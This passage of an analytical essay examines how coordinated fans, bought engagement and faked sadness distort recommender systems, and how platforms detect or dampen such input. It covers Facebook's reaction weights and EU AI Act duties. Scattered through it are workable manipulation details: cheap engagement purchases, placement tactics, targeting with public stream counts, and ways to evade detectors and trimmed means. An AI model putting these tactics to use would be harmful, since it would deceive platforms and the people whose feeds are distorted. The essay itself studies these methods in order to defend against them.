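Coordination clearly helps. When 200 fans put the song in random places, the model never recommended it. Placing it second, fourth or sixth in every playlist achieved nothing even with 2,000 fans. But even an amplification of 23 means the song reaches only about one playlist in 220. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner put the highest amplification at about 25. They mention it both for as few as 60 playlists, which would mean a reach of 0.15%, and for 0.025% of the data (about 250 playlists), which would mean 0.6%.

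The fans need to know which songs are rare, but only the platform has the full figures, so the researchers also tried Spotify's public stream counts from 2024, although the playlists were at least seven years older. Using these counts, a group controlling 0.1% of the playlists still achieved about half the amplification it would have had with perfect information.

Other listeners and artists lost little. Even when a group controlled more than 3% of the playlists, fewer than 15% of the new song's recommendations displaced a song that would have suited the listener. The losses were spread over songs of every level of popularity. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner distinguish collective action from an attack partly because the losses are small and widely spread, the accounts are real, and each playlist changes by only one song. They acknowledge that a popular artist, or one person with many playlists,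 could use the same method for less sympathetic purposes.

The fans don't have to fake an emotion, since they may well love the song. But they could use the same method to send a false emotional signal by adding a cheerful song to hundreds of heartbreak playlists. The service would then start recommending the song to people who make such playlists, even if it had no emotion detector.

### Reactions for sale

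Anyone without enough willing fans can buy engagement. Since 2019, NATO StratCom COE, a research centre in Riga that studies strategic communications, has bought fake engagement on live platforms and counted how much of it stays online. In the first experiment, €300 bought about 54,000 comments, likes, views and followers, and four fifths of them were still online after four weeks. In a later round, the centre paid €279 for 114,061 fake engagements, mostly views, and more than 96% lasted four weeks.

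For the latest round, described in *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts (2026) created 28 fake accounts, published 126 non-political posts on seven platforms and spent about €250. They received roughly 99,000 likes, comments, shares and views from 30,011 accounts. They checked the engagement after four weeks and the accounts after five.

| Platform | Fake accounts removed | Fake engagement still online |
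|---|---|---|
| VKontakte | 96% | 70% |
| X | 82% | 43% |
| YouTube | 55% | 56% |
| Bluesky | 55% | 100% |
| Facebook | 39% | 79% |
| Instagram | 22% | 84% |
| TikTok | 4% | 68% or 83% |

Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues give both figures for TikTok without explaining the difference. On average, the platforms removed 50.4% of the fake accounts, compared with 13% in 2024. The 50.4% is the average of the seven platforms' rates, not the share of all 30,011 accounts that were removed.

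Deleting a fake account often leaves its engagement in place. VKontakte, a Russian social network, deleted almost all of the fake accounts, but 70% of the engagement they had delivered stayed up. Bluesky deleted more than half of the accounts but none of the engagement. Engagement matters more than accounts to anyone trying to distort a recommender, because a like can still affect a ranking after the account behind it is gone.

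User reports didn't help much. No platform removed more than a quarter of the sample of fake accounts that the researchers reported. TikTok removed the fake activity from posts that the researchers showed it directly, but not from the other posts. It did better with advertisements, where none of the fake comments the researchers bought appeared. On Instagram advertisements, the sellers delivered more than three times as many comments as the researchers ordered.

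A fake like can stay online for four weeks without changing what anyone sees. The platform may leave it visible but ignore it when ranking posts, or it may count the like within minutes and remove it only after it has affected the ranking. The researchers also bought general engagement, not sad or angry reactions, so their results show that mass reactions are cheap, but not that a platform would interpret them as a change of mood. Researchers could test this by publishing pairs of similar posts, buying sad reactions for one post in each pair, and comparing how many real people see each post and what else the platform shows them.

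## Which defences limit the damage, and what do they cost people who really are sad?

A service can intervene at several stages before a bought reaction or a faked frown changes what anyone sees. It can remove fake accounts, give doubtful input less weight, wait for a second signal, limit how much a profile changes, or ask the user. Unlike adversarial training, these defences don't require changing the detector, but each affects some people who really are sad. The published tests measure how well a defence finds fake accounts or protects an average, not how much it reduces the distortion in a sad person's recommendations.

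### Finding accounts that act together

Someone who runs hundreds of fake accounts often has them post the same links and hashtags. *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior* (Silva, Pote and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to look for this overlap. The method lists what each account shared, gives rare items more weight than popular ones, and scores the similarity of each pair of accounts from 0 to 1.

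A high similarity score isn't enough, because busy accounts look alike by chance. If two equally active accounts picked hashtags at random, their typical similarity would rise from about 0.2 with ten uses each to above 0.9 with 500. Silva and colleagues therefore estimate how often chance would produce a score as high as the observed one, given how active the two accounts are and how popular each item is. In data on a Cuban influence campaign, two pairs of accounts both scored about 0.74. Chance would produce a score that high less than 1% of the time for the quieter pair and more than 90% of the time for the busier one.

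A test on nine known campaigns measured how often the method ranked a random campaign account as more suspicious than a random ordinary one. Guessing would score 0.5. The best version averaged about 0.75, but results ranged from 1.0 for a Venezuelan campaign to 0.34 for an Iranian one, whose accounts tended to rank as less suspicious than ordinary ones. The method also needs plenty of activity to compare. About half of the 9,822 campaign accounts had too little, and an account that sells a single sad reaction would have even less.

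Shared software is another clue. *Information Operations Exploit APIs to Manipulate Social Media* (2026) uses the app that accounts post through as one sign of a common origin, but has to correct for popular apps, which thousands of unconnected people use. Timing is a weaker clue than it used to be. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025) warns that AI-run accounts can vary their wording and posting rhythm while working towards the same goal. According to *Beyond Content* (2026), when accounts mix in harmless activity, detectors that study sequences of actions cope better than those that study only text.

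Recommenders have a similar problem with fake profiles. *SemanticShield* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared several detectors on stored ratings from 6,040 real film viewers, with about 60 fake profiles added. The table converts the detectors' average rates across six kinds of attack into numbers of accounts.

| Detector | Fakes caught, of 60 | Real users wrongly flagged, of 6,040 |
|---|---|---|
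| PCA-VarSelect | 13 | 1,014 |
| GAGE | 24 | 1,502 |
| DGA-MFCA | 35 | 608 |
| CBS | 57 | 96 |
| SemanticShield | 60 | 4 |

CBS wrongly flags more real people than it catches fakes, though its results otherwise look excellent. SemanticShield first picks out accounts that closely resemble another account or that favour unpopular items. It then uses a small language model to assess, from the titles and descriptions in each account's history, whether a real person would have chosen those items. The model was trained on the same six kinds of attack, but it also caught at least 96% of the fakes from two kinds that were not in its training data.

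Attackers who adapt are harder to catch. When Nguyen and colleagues tried five detectors, including GAGE, on their coordinated AI accounts, only about a third of the flagged accounts were fake. About half of all accounts in the tests seem to have been fake, so flagging at random would have worked better.

These methods pose the greatest risk to people who behave alike for good reasons. Members of a bereavement group may share the same obscure poem, link to the same helpline and post on the same anniversary. Correcting for popularity won't stop them being flagged, because hardly anyone else shares that poem. *Detecting Coordinated Behaviour on Video-First Platforms* (2025) found a comparable problem on TikTok, where people who used a party's hashtag to criticise it could be clustered with its supporters. A service could check identities instead, but Yan and Van Roy point out that asking for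 something like a credit card number would invade privacy and drive people away from services that don't otherwise take payments.

### Medians, trimmed means and trust

A service can also leave suspicious accounts in place but reduce their influence. It can replace the average rating with the median, or middle value, or with a trimmed mean, which drops the k highest and k lowest ratings and averages the rest. As *KeTS* (2025) explains, k should be at least the number of attackers, so trimming works only if attackers are fewer than half of the contributors. It would fail for a song with ten honest reviews and twenty fake ones.

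Suppose ten people rate how a playlist made them feel, from 0 to 10. Seven answer 7 and three answer 2. The mean is 5.5, but the median and the trimmed mean with k = 3 are both 7. Using either of these instead of the mean is right if the three low ratings came from vandals, but if they came from depressed listeners whom the playlist made worse, the service ignores its only warning. It can't distinguish these cases from the ratings alone, whatever formula it uses.

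The measured benefit is modest. *Effective and secure federated online learning to rank* (2024) tested both methods, the median and trimming, on search rankings that many users' systems learn together from clicks. When 10% of the contributors were malicious, the median brought no significant improvement, and on one dataset it made the rankings worse. Both methods helped more when 20% or 30% were malicious. An attacker who knows about the trimming can submit values that are low but not extreme, so that the service discards honest low ratings instead.

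Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing*, make the same objection to medians and trimmed means in a different setting, where organisations jointly check whether a language model treats two groups of people equally, each using its own data. A hospital with unusual patients gets unusual results, and both methods discard those results, although the audit isn't representative without them.

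Trust weights depend on who contributes, not on how unusual the contribution is. *Solidago* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2022) describes the system behind Tournesol, a site where people compare YouTube videos and say which they would recommend more widely. A user starts with a trust score of 1 if their email address comes from an institution that controls who gets an address. Trusted users can vouch for others, but the total trust one person passes on directly is always less than 0.8, even if they vouch for a thousand fake accounts.

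Untrusted users' ratings still count, up to a limit. For each video, the system can give these users a total of at most 2 extra votes plus a tenth of the combined trust of everyone who rated it. If 30 fully trusted people and 1,000 untrusted accounts rate a video publicly, the untrusted accounts share 5 votes, or about 14% of the total. Without the limit, they would have 97%. An attacker would therefore gain more influence by obtaining a few trusted accounts than by creating thousands of new ones.

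The 1,000 might be real people. Someone with an ordinary email address and no friends on the site has almost no influence, and isolated people are more likely to be in that position. Tournesol also counts private ratings at half weight, because outsiders can't audit them. A person who doesn't want colleagues to know they watch videos about depression therefore has to choose between privacy and a full vote.

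### Waiting for a second signal

A wellbeing app might respond only when a person's voice and writing both suggest sadness. Suppose the voice and text detectors each catch 70% of sad users and wrongly flag 20% of other users, and their errors are independent. Requiring both to detect sadness reduces wrong flags to 4% of other users, but the app catches only 49% of sad users. It will tend to miss people who write about despair but speak steadily, or who sound distressed but write that they are fine.

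Requiring the voice and text detectors to agree works better against tampering than against acting. An attacker who alters an audio file may not be able to alter the text as well, whereas a person pretending to be sad will usually choose words and a tone of voice that match. Both detectors would then tend to be wrong together, so the false-alarm rate for people faking sadness could be nearly as high as with one detector.

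Silva and colleagues' results suggest how much extra signals help, although their method adds up evidence from reposts, hashtags and links without requiring all three to agree. When they judged each account by its most suspicious partner, using all three signals instead of only the strongest raised the average score from 0.63 to 0.72. When they considered all of an account's partners, the score was about 0.75 with either one signal or three. A second signal seems to help most when a service has little other evidence, as with a new user.

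### Limits and fading

In the moving-average example earlier, five false signals in a row raised a user's sadness score from 0 to 0.67. Suppose the service lets the score rise by at most 0.2 a day and halves it every night. One evening of pretending then raises the score to 0.2, and two nights later it is down to 0.05. If the user pretends every evening, the score reaches 0.2, then 0.3, then 0.35, but never exceeds 0.4, because at that level the nightly halving removes as much as the user can add in a day.

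Someone who is miserable every evening never scores above 0.4 either, so an app that offers support at 0.5 will never offer it to them. The service could lower the threshold or let scores fade more slowly, but both changes would also help a patient faker. A slow response to real sadness does little harm in a music service, but it may defeat the purpose of a service meant to notice people in trouble.

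Limiting each participant's influence worked well in audits simulated by Biswas and colleagues. Each participant could contribute only a fixed number of results per round, and the others gave less weight to any participant whose new results were inconsistent with its earlier ones. When 23% of participants were attackers, the error in the final estimate stayed between 0.02 and 0.05, while robust averaging produced errors of up to 0.26. In one example, the gap being estimated was 0.23, so an error of 0.26 could hide it completely.

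The consistency check would be risky to apply to emotions. It works in an audit because each honest participant draws from a fixed set of data, so their results shouldn't drift. People's emotions do change, so a cheerful user who becomes depressed would look just like an account that had started to lie. A fake account that has claimed to be sad since its first day would pass.

A service can also delay recommendations for new users. Yan and Van Roy suggest requiring them to rate a set number of products first, so that their own history can outweigh other people's false data. In the meantime, a new user in distress would see only general content.

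*Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021), a Washington Post report based on internal documents, says that a data scientist discovered in 2019 that Facebook's scores for ranking posts had no upper limit. The average post scored a few hundred, but a few reached a billion. Facebook could halve the score of a post that its software judged harmful, but a post that started with a billion points would still appear at the top of the feed.

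### Asking first

When a service detects possible sadness, it can ask "Would you like something quieter tonight?" before it changes anything. The user can then correct the detector if it picked up a neighbour's television or relied on a joke from last week. Asking first can prevent mistakes that people would otherwise have to fix with the "not interested" button. A mood menu like Deezer's removes the need to guess, because users choose the mood themselves.

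Asking users whether they are sad does little against deliberate faking, because a person who wants sad songs will say yes, and so will a program that runs fake accounts. It works better when somebody else has tampered with the signal, because the attacker also has to get the user to agree.

The questions can become a nuisance. The detector from the earlier example catches 70% of sad people and wrongly flags 20% of the others. If 50 of 1,000 listeners were sad, the service would question 225 people, 190 of whom would be fine, and miss 15 of the sad listeners. Some of the 35 sad listeners it did question would probably say no, particularly if other people could see the phone or classmates had once accused them of sadfishing. A wellbeing service shouldn't treat "no" as proof that nothing is wrong.

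### Facebook's angry face

Facebook has tried the simplest defence, which is to stop counting an emotional signal. In 2016 it gave users five reactions besides the "like": "love", "haha", "wow", "sad" and "angry". From 2017 its ranking formula treated each of them as worth five likes. The company reasoned that choosing a reaction took more effort than tapping "like" and so showed a stronger impression. It was also trying to reverse a decline in how much people posted. In public it said that reactions counted "a little more than likes". Merrill and Oremus give the later weights, in likes:

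| From | "Love" and "sad" | "Angry" |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 | 5 |
| 2018 | 4 | 4 |
| 2020 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| September 2020 | 2 | 0 |

An employee had warned early on that favouring controversial posts could let in more spam, abuse and clickbait. In 2019 Facebook's data scientists found that angry reactions were much more common on misinformation, toxic posts and low-quality news. That April the company introduced a way to demote posts with a disproportionate share of angry reactions, though it is unclear from the documents how it used this. Staff also proposed different weights for different reactions, but at the last minute the company dropped the plan for a worldwide change. In 2020 research showed that people disliked angry reactions to their own posts, and that September Facebook cut the weight of "angry" to zero.

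After Facebook stopped counting "angry" reactions, users saw less misinformation, "disturbing" content and graphic violence, according to the company's data scientists, and were as active as before. Facebook changed other weights at the same time, which may explain part of the improvement. But the company had apparently gained little from counting "angry" reactions for three years.

Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* rightly criticised the Post for implying that Facebook had singled out anger, when all five reactions had the same weight. A 2020 document put weekly use at 11 billion "love" reactions and 429 million "angry" ones, so at equal weights love added about 26 times as many points. Anger did damage because it was concentrated on bad posts.

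The reported reasons for the change do not include faked reactions. The documents do describe political figures "weaponizing" the angry reaction, but a politician can do that by provoking real anger. Gaming did play a part in the wider revision, in which Facebook also stopped counting one-character comments. These had been worth 15 likes each, and people often posted them to push something up the feed. Some sincere reactions also misled the system. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, had encouraged people to use the angry face for things they disliked, although this made Facebook show them more of the same.

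The revision made faked sadness slightly more valuable. A false "sad" reaction counted for 1.5 likes before September 2020 and for two afterwards.

### Better detection, or no inferred emotion?

Some people want platforms to stop inferring emotion, for reasons that would apply even if nobody faked sadness. Pereira and Rodrigues argue that even an accurate reading would let a platform keep people watching, or sell them things, when they are most vulnerable. People who know that software is analysing their faces may also suppress what they feel. Better detection of faking would make both problems worse, because it needs more recordings and longer histories.

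It would also make people who express themselves unusually prove that they are sincere. Pereira and Rodrigues expect systems trained on narrow data to misread ethnic minorities, autistic people and speakers of non-standard dialects. Their evidence on autism is thin, since the study they cite is about how autistic adults recognise other people's emotions, not how software reads theirs. The general concern is still reasonable, because if only about one "fake" flag in ten is correct, as in the earlier calculation, people whose expressions are unusual but sincere have little protection against being wrongly flagged.

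The best argument for improving detection comes from services meant to notice distress. Someone who is thinking about suicide may never choose "sad" from a menu or answer a question honestly, but may reveal it in passing over several conversations. A service that refused to infer anything would miss that person even if nobody else was faking. If false alarms from pretenders overwhelm human reviewers, better detection could help the reviewers reach people in danger sooner. Giving up emotion detectors also wouldn't remove emotion from recommendations, since TikTok's feeds filled with sad videos in tests that showed no sign of a mood detector.

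The case for no longer inferring people's moods is stronger in music, films and advertising, where services can use a menu or a question to find out what people want, and a wrong guess about mood helps nobody. In crisis support, it makes sense to keep inferring distress, because missing someone in distress is worse than a false alarm, provided that suspected faking alone never blocks help. Both kinds of service can still search for fake accounts, which doesn't require judging whether a feeling is real.

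### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act settles part of this argument for certain uses. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed some of the Act's duties in July 2026, which leaves the following timetable.

| Rule | Applies from | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on inferring emotions at work and in education | 2 February 2025 | Yes |
| Duty to tell people that emotion recognition is in use | 2 August 2026 | Yes |
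| Duty to make high-risk systems resist data poisoning | 2 December 2027 | No |

The ban has exceptions for medical and safety reasons. CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices* lists uses the ban doesn't cover, including tracking call-centre customers' emotions by voice and inferring emotions from written text. An employer in the EU therefore can't score workers' smiles to judge their mood, but this ban doesn't stop it from running a sentiment detector on their messages.

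The EU AI Act's rules on emotion recognition do not cover text because the Act defines emotion recognition as using biometric data, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* explains. Faces and voices can supply such data, but posts, mood ratings and the time someone spends on a sad video do not, so the rules exclude most of the affective recommenders in the research literature.

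The organisation that uses the system must inform people by the time they first encounter it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems* confirm that this duty took effect in August, and White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* notes that the postponement did not affect it. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update* gives the examples of a wearable that infers mood and a game that captures a player's expressions. People may behave differently once they have been informed, as people did when they expected an AI to assess them.

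Emotion recognition that the Act doesn't ban counts as high-risk, according to Addleshaw Goddard. Article 15 will require providers to take appropriate measures against poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause errors. It targets technical attacks, so it probably won't require anyone to detect convincingly faked sadness. Systems on the market before 2 December 2027 will generally be exempt from the high-risk duties unless their design changes significantly after that date, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A company could therefore launch a detector in 2026 with no defence against poisoning and sell it for years without adding one, as long as the design didn't change significantly.
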